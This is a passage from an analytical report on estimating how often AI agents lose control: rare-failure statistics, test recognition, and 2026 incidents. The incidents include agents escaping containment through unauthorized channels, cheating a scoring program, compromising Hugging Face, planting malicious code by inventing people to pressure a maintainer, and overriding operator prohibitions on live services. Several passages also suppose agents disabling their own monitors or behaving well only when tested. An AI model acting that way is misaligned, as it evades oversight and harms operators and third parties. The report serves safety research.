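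So a funder who trusted the inputs and the diagram could prioritise alignment techniques and computing limits without knowing how dependent the barriers are on one another. The paper's own test moved four groups of barriers to the ends of their ranges. Alignment techniques had the largest effect of the four, changing the total by about 10.5 per cent of its value in either direction. The paper didn't test computing limits as a group, but applying the same test to them gives a slightly larger effect, about 11.6 per cent.

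The ranking is much less secure if the diagram is wrong. Alignment techniques and computing limits come first largely because each appears on three of the six paths. Shutdown mechanisms appear on only one, but a working kill switch could also stop an AI that was improving itself, gathering resources, hiding its goals or refusing correction. Adding a kill switch with the same 60 per cent failure rate to those four paths moves shutdown mechanisms from fifth place to first, with no new evidence about how well they work. If the barriers are independent, halving the failure rates of the shutdown mechanisms then lowers the total by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for computing limits and 1.7 for alignment techniques.

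The test also treats every halving as equally achievable. On the original diagram with independent barriers, improving the shutdown mechanisms gives a little over half the benefit of improving alignment techniques. If improving the shutdown mechanisms cost only a third as much, a funder with a limited budget would do better to start there. The preprint doesn't estimate costs, so its ranking isn't enough to decide how to spend the money.

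## Estimating rare failures from test samples

The failure rates in the bowtie came from expert judgement, because nobody can test safeguards against an AI system that doesn't exist yet. A developer that has built a system can run it thousands of times and count the failures. But the most damaging failures should be rare, so the count will often be zero, which is consistent with many different failure rates.

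### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an AI agent fails on each task with probability *p*, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can look for the failure rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. If the failure rate were above 3/n, more than 95 per cent of tests with *n* samples would produce at least one failure, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate when a test produces none.

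After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If customers use the agent a million times a day, the test hasn't ruled out 300 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean runs. In the server example, 300 clean trials would support a claim that the monitor misses no more than one dangerous command in 100. But the misleading summary accompanied only one dangerous command in 1,000, so about three in four tests of that size would not include it.

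The true rate may be far below the bound, but how far below the tester should expect it to be depends on what she believed before the test. If she began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after *n* clean runs she should put the probability that the next *m* will also be clean at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean runs, she should give even odds that the next 10,000 will be clean, and only a 1 per cent chance that the next million will be. That starting point is pessimistic, and someone with good reason to expect a tiny failure rate can be more confident, though the extra confidence comes from that reason and not from the test.

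Larger tests do help. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared language models on templates for maths problems, with an evaluation size of one million. Two models that would both score above 99.9 per cent on one template turned out to differ by a factor of about 2.5, with failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 per cent. Where a model never failed, the upper bound was still 5.3 per million. (The rule above gives 3 per million. The higher figure corresponds to a stricter standard, under which so clean a record would have only a 0.5 per cent chance.)

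### The result from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a control system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this standard fails, on average, about once every ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

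Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment Butler and Finelli analyzed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected relying on several separately written programs to check one another, because no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

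Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the dependability required of critical software is often near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating it is more often the obstacle than achieving it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

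Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing time falls to about 16 months. AI agents partly fit this description. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an aircraft system, but an AI company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. A million test runs may therefore be feasible, but supporting a claim of one failure in a billion runs would take three billion runs without a failure, and a person or an automated grader would have to judge every result.

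### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Testers can measure how close a system came to failing as well as whether it failed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behavior. Two queries that both produced harmless answers may have very different elicitation probabilities, and the queries with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk.

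Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. It is roughly the worst that a developer should expect among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

The constants *c* and *k* come from the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, which is two thirds in the invented example below.

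| Number of queries | log₁₀ of Q(n) | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked the 1,000 test queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But the developer could predict from the trend in the first two rows that at least one of a million users will probably find a query that produces a harmful answer one time in 15.

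The justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use, for example, to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape and fit its two constants to the ten highest test scores.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the riskiest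 ones.

Those are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the misses were large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. (Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms.)

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to help write 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants, and forecast which would lead an assistant to choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts for the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. These questions are closer to loss of control than chemistry questions are, but choosing an answer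 about avoiding shutdown is very different from actually avoiding shutdown.

Jones and colleagues' largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, because they needed the true answer for comparison. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. They expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked it over that distance. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that estimates of this kind use only a small part of the sample. Here, a test of 1,000 queries supplies only ten points for estimating the line's slope.

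*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and fine-tunes the AI model until forecasts of its highest risk scores become accurate. A predictable failure rate would be useful in a risk model even if the rate were no lower. Users of this method would still need to show that the AI model stays predictable on tasks unlike those in its training.

### Making the failure common on purpose

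Another way to study a rare failure is to make it common in the test and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Suppose an agent is safe except on an unusual kind of task that makes up 1 in 100,000 of its work, and that it fails on a fifth of those. The overall failure rate is 2 in a million, so ordinary testing would need 500,000 runs to expect a single failure. A tester who suspects the unusual tasks can make them half of a 1,000-run test and will see about 100 failures. Since these tasks are 50,000 times as common in her test as in real use, she divides by 50,000:

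(100 / 1,000) / 50,000 = 0.000002

She recovered the correct rate with 1,000 runs, but to do so she had to know which kind of task to concentrate on and how common such tasks are in practice. If she had concentrated on the wrong kind of task, she would probably have seen no failures and estimated a rate of zero.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this approach with activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding any failures. The tester runs ordinary inputs, records the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a word, and fits a probability distribution to them. She then calculates how often that distribution would produce the unwanted word. The paper's best version of this method split each record into two parts and recombined the parts across records as if they were independent, which turned about 65,000 records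 into more than four billion artificial ones.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested two methods, importance sampling and activation extrapolation, on three very small language models. It defined a failure as the model choosing one particular word or word fragment. It selected failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured over more than four billion runs, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

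Wu and Hilton nevertheless remained more interested in activation extrapolation, because some failures are practically impossible to find by search. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but the chance of getting that code is easy to calculate if the output is treated as random. This matters for loss of control because an AI system that misbehaved only on a cue nobody could guess would pose the same problem for importance sampling.

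Their ranking also depended on how they scored the methods. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which their scoring rule could not handle, so they adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced the scoring rule with one that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The paper's own method was often the most accurate when both errors counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the 2024 recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a catastrophic failure.

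Parulekar and Liu's method is a form of multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. For example, nine successive one-in-ten chances make one in a billion. The tester keeps the samples that came closest to failing, generates new ones that resemble them, and repeats. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the same idea without access to the model's internals. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often a model would produce extremely long or repetitive output. They tested 12 models, including two commercial systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behavior happens in use, because they drew prompts from an artificial distribution of word fragments to make the calculation possible.

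Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, brought importance sampling closer to practical safety testing. They tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests that the models had been trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when asked each one 10,000 times. To avoid so many repetitions, they altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled from that, and weighted each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate a harmful-answer probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. If they had instead drawn 500 samples from the original model and found no harmful answers, their upper bound on the probability would have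 been 60 times as high.

Jones and colleagues had mostly measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took too many samples. Angell and colleagues put their better estimates of the chance of any harmful answer into an extreme-value forecast and found that it reliably predicted the worst risk among queries they had held back. The test was fairly easy, though. They had made 25 rewordings of each request and split the whole collection at random, so most of the held-back queries were rewordings of requests already in the sample. The held-back set was also only about twice the size of the sample.

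*PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behavior, so that developers could see what it looks like before release. No method it evaluated was both efficient and faithful to how the model behaves, even for behaviors as simple as text that matches a fixed pattern.

### When deployment differs from the test

Each of these methods estimates a failure rate for a particular mix of inputs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats that mix, called the operational profile, as part of what the tester must specify. Suppose an agent fails once in a million ordinary tasks but once in 1,000 tasks that involve an old kind of database. If such databases appear in one test task in 1,000, the measured failure rate is about 2 in a million, but a customer who uses them in half of its tasks would see a rate of about 500 in a million.

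Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for better models. Even small differences between queries can matter. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent.

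A developer can reduce the mismatch by testing on real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations between people and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. This gives a forecast that the company can check after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in error rates 92 per cent of the time for GPT-5 models. But it counts failures directly, so the 3/n rule still limits what it can show about rare ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents it as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

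A more serious problem arises when the failure needs a situation that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose one task in 50,000 gives an agent a password that would let it switch off its own monitor, and the agent does so nine times out of ten. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 98 per cent chance of including no such task. The ten riskiest tasks in the test would be risky for unrelated reasons, and a line drawn through them would not measure the risk from the password. At a million tasks a day, the agent would switch off its monitor about 18 times a day. The developer would need 150,000 test tasks for a 95 per cent chance of including the situation even once, unless somebody had thought of it and added it deliberately. A hazard analysis like the one Carlucci and colleagues carried out can help by giving testers a list of situations to stage.

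### When the AI system recognises the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Wu and Hilton describe the worst exception, a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or real use and behaves well only in training. Testing such a model more in the same way would produce more clean results without lowering the risk.

A tester who knows how often the agent recognises a test can easily calculate the loss of information. Suppose an agent recognises 99 per cent of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Of 10,000 clean runs, only 100 are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. At a million uses a day, that is 30,000 possible failures instead of 300. If the judge that checks the results misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. If the agent recognises every test, there is no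 bound. In practice the tester doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognises, and an agent that hid its intentions might also hide that it recognised a test.

Williams and colleagues say that most safety evaluations before release are generally recognizable as tests. This removes the usual reason for assuming that test results apply to real use, though it doesn't show that models behave better in tests. OpenAI's alignment blog describes evidence from real use as less vulnerable to this problem, but says outside evaluators usually can't get it because the conversations are private. A company's own staff are therefore often the people best placed to check its estimate of how often a rare failure occurs.

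Replaying old conversations is also least developed for the systems that cause the most concern. Williams and colleagues found tool use the hardest to replay, because the files, websites and programs an agent works with change as it acts, and the tester has to rebuild them. They have some evidence that simulating them can work, but a capable agent could still infer from any mistake in the simulation, such as a website that never updates, that nothing it does there is real.

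## What the 2026 incidents and contained experiments can tell a risk model

In several exercises that developers and evaluators ran in 2026, AI agents acted on real companies and people. Nobody lost control permanently, but these cases are the closest thing yet to a failure record for highly autonomous AI systems.

### Exercises that reached real targets

The largest case came from a hacking test at OpenAI in July. The company was testing several models with reduced safeguards, including an unreleased research model, behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorized channels, got onto the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

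Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior and published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept it. Cheating on a test is a much smaller goal than those in ASI-PATH or *AI 2027*, but it was enough to lead the agents through several barriers.

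The agents were most active where the test was hardest. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the experts who built the test suspected that a few of its tasks were impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From these figures, Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculated that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

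(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The ratio describes discussion and not attacks, but it gives testers a specific condition to vary.

OpenAI had warnings. Its technical report covers related agent activity in May and early July, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue. The detection barrier worked but the response barrier failed, so an event tree for this incident would need a separate branch for each. Mylius's hazard analysis had included a similar scenario, in which staff detect an attempted leak and let the agent continue.

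In July, Anthropic disclosed three real-world incidents from its own hacking evaluations. Bouke's summary of the company's disclosures includes two cases that a simple count of failures would misrepresent. One research model broke into a real computer, realized that the computer had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task it could not complete, and tried seven more times after the abort command failed because somebody had misconfigured it.

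Bouke collected 22 published incidents from January 2025 to 26 September 2026. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one happened in ordinary deployment, when an agent deleted a company's production database in 2025. These counts are poor evidence of where agents misbehave most, because developers watch their own tests closely and mostly cannot see what happens on a customer's servers.

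### Ten runs out of 122

Most incident reports describe what went wrong but don't give the number of similar runs that went right. The exception comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it ran agents based on seven models through a hacking exercise on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

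Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate would be 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the following breakdown.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
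| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The overall rate depends heavily on how often AISI tested each model. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been about 21 per cent.

Even the interval for one model is probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs were therefore only as informative as 40 independent ones (an invented figure), the overall interval would widen to 3–21 per cent.

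A larger sample would solve that problem but would still come from an unusual situation. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, although AISI points out that agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

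The 8 per cent figure is far too high for ordinary work. For agents that perform a million tasks a day, it would imply about 80,000 runs like these every day, and people would have noticed that many. The rate in deployment may still not be negligible. Deployed agents may work for longer and hold more valuable permissions than AISI's did, and fewer people read their logs.

### The number that precursor analysis needs

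Risk modelers also need to know what such an event implies about catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same question about minor reactor failures. Lewis's review group recommended in 1978 that the commission analyze precursors as they occurred, and the commission began a program to do so in 1979.

The analysts start with a real event, such as a pump that failed to start. They mark the pump as failed in the relevant event tree and leave every other safeguard at its usual probability of failure. The tree then gives the chance that the rest would have failed too. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. No accident followed, but the regulator's analysts estimated about a 6 in 1,000 chance that the plant's condition over the previous year would have led to core damage.

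To estimate how often a catastrophe should happen, the analysts multiply the frequency of each kind of event by its chance of going all the way. This is the same as adding up the chances for all the events on record and dividing by the years of operation:

catastrophes per reactor-year ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years

Suppose 400 reactor-years produce 20 events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe and two that each had a 1 in 10 chance. These chances add up to 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22, which gives an estimate of one catastrophe in about 1,800 reactor-years. The two near misses account for ten elevenths of the sum, so if their chances are misjudged, getting the other 20 right improves the estimate little.

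Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka published the program's first estimate in 1982, in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They examined reports from American plants for 1969 to 1979, found 169 significant precursors, and estimated one case of severe core damage in roughly 220 to 590 reactor-years. That rate was between 34 and 90 times as high as the estimate from Rasmussen's team, which had put a core melt, a slightly narrower category, at one in 20,000 reactor-years.

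Three Mile Island fell within the period and accounted for much of the difference. The nuclear industry's safety institute called the new figure far too high. At that rate, the roughly 4,500 American reactor-years since then would have produced about 8 to 20 more such accidents, but there have been none. Some of that gap is probably real improvement, because plants changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island. So the precursor method had its own large errors, but it used evidence from operating plants that the 1975 study lacked.

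For AI agents, the frequency of precursors is partly known. AISI's count gives it for one exercise, and a company that logged all its agents' runs could calculate it for others. The chance that a precursor would have continued to catastrophe is unknown. If each of AISI's ten runs had a 1 in a million chance of doing so, the expected rate would be one catastrophe in 12 million runs. At 1 in 1,000, it would be one in 12,000 runs, and the incident record contains no evidence for choosing between these figures.

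Researchers could estimate how likely some early steps are to succeed. For instance, they could submit disguised malicious code to maintainers who had agreed to take part and count how often it got through. But nobody has an event tree with measured probabilities for the later steps.

The missing number also depends on what the agent would have chosen to do next. METR says incident investigations should establish, among other things, whether the agent would have been willing to do something more severe under different circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could test this by restarting the agent from a point in its log and changing the opportunities available to it, provided it did not recognize the replay as a test.

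On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three people who investigated the OpenAI case called it a major warning shot that might be the last. If later agents are better at hiding what they do, a drop in recorded precursors could mean that the agents are safer or that monitors are missing more. A regulator counting pump failures could usually rule out the second explanation.

### Why a rate per run is not a rate per step

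AISI's figure is also a rate per run, and an agent may take hundreds of steps in a run. Bouke argues that a failure rate measured at a fixed step limit cannot be used as a risk per attempt, because it depends on both how dangerous each attempt is and how many attempts the agent gets.

Suppose an agent has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of doing something unauthorized that takes effect, which Bouke calls an escape. If nothing else can end the run before its step limit, the chance of an escape is 22 per cent within 50 steps (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and 63 per cent within 200. The same agent would look almost three times as dangerous in the longer test. A 22 per cent escape rate in a test with a 200-step limit would imply a chance of only about 0.125 per cent per step.

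Real runs usually do have other endings, since an agent may finish the task, or give up and ask for help. Bouke treats these outcomes as competing with escape at every step. If *e* is the chance of an escape at each step, *h* is the chance that the run ends in any way at that step, and both stay constant, then:

chance of escape within K steps = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

In the last column below, the agent also has a 2 per cent chance at each step of finishing or stopping safely, so *h* is 2.5 per cent.

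| Steps allowed | Escape is the only possible ending | Agent can also finish or stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 22% | 14% |
| 200 | 63% | 20% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% |

The chance of escape therefore has an upper limit if an agent readily gives up on an impossible task, but an agent that never gives up will eventually escape. By the same formula, a developer would have to end each run after 27 steps to keep the chance of escape below 10 per cent in the second case.

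Bouke splits the chance of escape further, into the chance that the agent attempts something unauthorized and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. In one test he cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. An incident log that recorded only successes would show a rate of 12 per cent and omit the 20 failed attempts. If a company then loosened the agent's permissions, the rate could rise sharply with no change in the AI model.

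A risk model needs another adjustment for large groups of agents. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping and they act independently, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one escapes. That chance could be as low as 0.1 per cent if one shared condition decides the outcome for all of them, or as high as 100 per cent if their escapes overlap as little as possible. The agents in the OpenAI case shared their discoveries, so each agent's chance of escaping probably changed as the others learned.

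None of the per-step percentages in these examples were measured. Bouke examined 102 published agent evaluations and found none that recorded everything needed to estimate his model. Seventy-nine did not distinguish running out of steps from failing, and only 26 counted stopping safely as a separate outcome. The evaluations also measured attempts in 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes, so even good estimates from two of them might not be comparable.

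The audit relied heavily on judgement. When a second reader assessed whether the task in each incident could have been done within the rules, the two readings agreed in only 55 per cent of cases. Assuming a constant chance per step is also a strong simplification. An agent that has failed 50 times may be much more willing to break a rule than one that has just started, and an agent that knows its step limit may behave differently near the end.

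### Removing a rule from an agent's memory

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested what makes AI agents more likely to take unauthorized actions. They ran five AI models through 1,800 office and computing tasks in which every tool and consequence was simulated. Each task was legitimate, and the agent could always complete it or report a problem without breaking any rules.

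Ying and colleagues varied three conditions. Some agents worked under pressure, such as a deadline. Some had an opportunity to break the operator's rule, through a tool that would let them do what it forbade. In the third, degraded condition, agents no longer had the rule in front of them. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can hold, so the software around the model replaces the history with a summary. The researchers wrote a summary that kept the goal but left out the prohibition.

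In one task, the operator told the agent to prepare a plan for restoring an earlier version of a live service but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. The check failed. When the summary included the prohibition, the agent asked the owner for permission. When the summary omitted it, the same model changed the live service.

The first experiment covered six kinds of task, with 300 runs in each cell of this table.

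| | No opportunity | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the rule | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rule missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the left column follow from the design, because Ying and colleagues counted only actions that took effect and these agents had no tool for a forbidden action. The experiment's finding is in the right column. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49 to 61 per cent when the rule was missing and the opportunity was present, and for one of the five models the rate fell slightly.

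Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task, each with pressure and an opportunity to break the rule. When the rule was missing, agents broke it in 62 per cent of 250 runs. When it was restored and nothing else changed, they broke it in none of 250. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations in those tasks. Shortening the history did not cause violations by itself, since agents whose summary kept the rule broke it in none of 100 runs. Agents whose summary left it out broke it in 87 per cent of runs, but that figure is less typical than it looks because it comes from the four tasks that had produced the most violations.

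To use these rates, an analyst needs to know how often the conditions occur in practice. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's tasks offer a forbidden opportunity, and the summary drops the rule in 5 per cent of those. With the rates from the first six kinds of task, the chance of a violation is:

0.01 × (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.093) ≈ 0.0012

That is 12 violations in 10,000 tasks, about three quarters of which come from agents that could see the rule. With the rates from the ten later kinds, the result is 3 in 10,000, all from missing rules. The first result would make better training or tighter permissions the priority, while the second would favor fixing the summaries. The choice depends on the 9.3 per cent, which Ying and colleagues treat as minor.

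The study calls each of these violations a loss of control, but on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, most would be deviations at worst. An operator who discovers an unauthorized change to a live service can usually reverse it. The study is therefore most useful for the early branches of an event tree, where it can supply a conditional probability that experts would otherwise have to guess.

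### A score that predicts which models fail

Running long simulations for every new model takes a lot of resources, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a predictor that needs fewer in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They used 29 short evaluations to score 13 AI models on three factors: motives that diverge from what people intend, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three factors, as at an AND gate, to get an overall score for each model.

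They then put the models through 400 longer simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective and another AI model, acting as the monitor, missed it. Across the 13 models, the overall score correlated with the average failure rate at 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). When Huang and colleagues compared individual model-scenario pairs, the correlation was 0.57, so the score explained about a third of the variation.

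The first result is promising, but 13 models are a small sample. A standard 95 per cent interval for the correlation is about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the cases are not all independent. The team also built each long scenario by combining a motive, an ability and a form of evasion from the list it used for the short evaluations, so some agreement between the two is unsurprising. A scenario designed by outsiders who hadn't seen the list would be a harder test.

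Huang and colleagues also used the score to choose a remedy for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Training it on examples that addressed its three worst motives reduced its failure rate from 32 to 25 per cent. Training on all five motives reduced the rate by the same amount but harmed the model's general abilities more. When they combined the targeted training with telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect, the rate fell to 22 per cent.

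A risk model can use the score to help rank AI models, but not as a probability. All 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, yet Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32 per cent of cases. Even that failure rate describes very particular circumstances. In one scenario, the agent had instructions to keep a secret copy of malicious code, and in another it was cast as the supreme authority over the future of AI. These simulations partly measure whether a model goes along with a harmful role. AISI's agents had no such instructions when they began inventing people on the internet, and a model's willingness to obey a bad instruction may be a poor guide to how often it would do something similar on its own.

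## The limits all these models share

A failure model does not have to start from a measured failure rate. The table compares nine models by purpose, structure, source of numbers, and what would prove them wrong.

| Model | Purpose | Structure | Source of numbers | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's reactor study | Estimate the risk of reactor accidents | Event trees and fault trees | Failure records for parts, plus judgement | A core-melt rate far from 1 in 20,000 reactor-years |
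| Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH | Map routes to an AI catastrophe | Fault tree | None at first, then illustrative figures | A superintelligence catastrophe without one of the six conditions |
| Carlsmith's argument | Estimate the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 | Six premises multiplied together | His own judgement | Before a catastrophe, only evidence against a premise |
| *AI 2027* | Show in detail how control could be lost | Dated story with two endings | Trends and judgement | Missed dates, for the early chapters only |
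| Wisakanto and colleagues' procedure | Find and rate the hazards of one AI system | Search through the system's properties | Assessors' judgement, informed by tests | A serious harm that the search missed |
| Murray and colleagues' cyber models | Estimate the extra damage from AI-assisted attacks | Attack steps multiplied together | Crime data, benchmarks, human and simulated experts | Losses that don't change as predicted |
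| Carlucci and colleagues' hazard analysis | Find ways to lose control of a coding agent | Control diagram | None | An incident with a cause it doesn't list |
| The 2026 bowtie | Estimate the chance of loss of control by 2070 | Threats and barriers | Published estimates, converted by the authors | No single outcome |
| Jones and colleagues' forecasts | Predict the worst answer among many queries | Curve fitted to the riskiest queries | Test samples | A different result in a larger sample |

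The worse the outcome, the harder the model is to check. Police forces count cybercrime losses every year, but nobody has a record of permanent losses of control. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to compare it with, but that people build these models to avoid those outcomes.

Even waiting to see what happens would settle little. Suppose a reader gives even odds to the bowtie's estimate of 12.8 per cent and a rival estimate of 1 per cent. If people are still in control in 2070, that result had a probability of 87.2 per cent under the bowtie's estimate and 99 per cent under the rival. The reader should still give the bowtie's estimate a 47 per cent chance of being the better one, down from 50.

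### What experiments, incidents and experts leave out

Risk modelers take their numbers from experiments, incident records and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues found serious gaps in all three, drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance.

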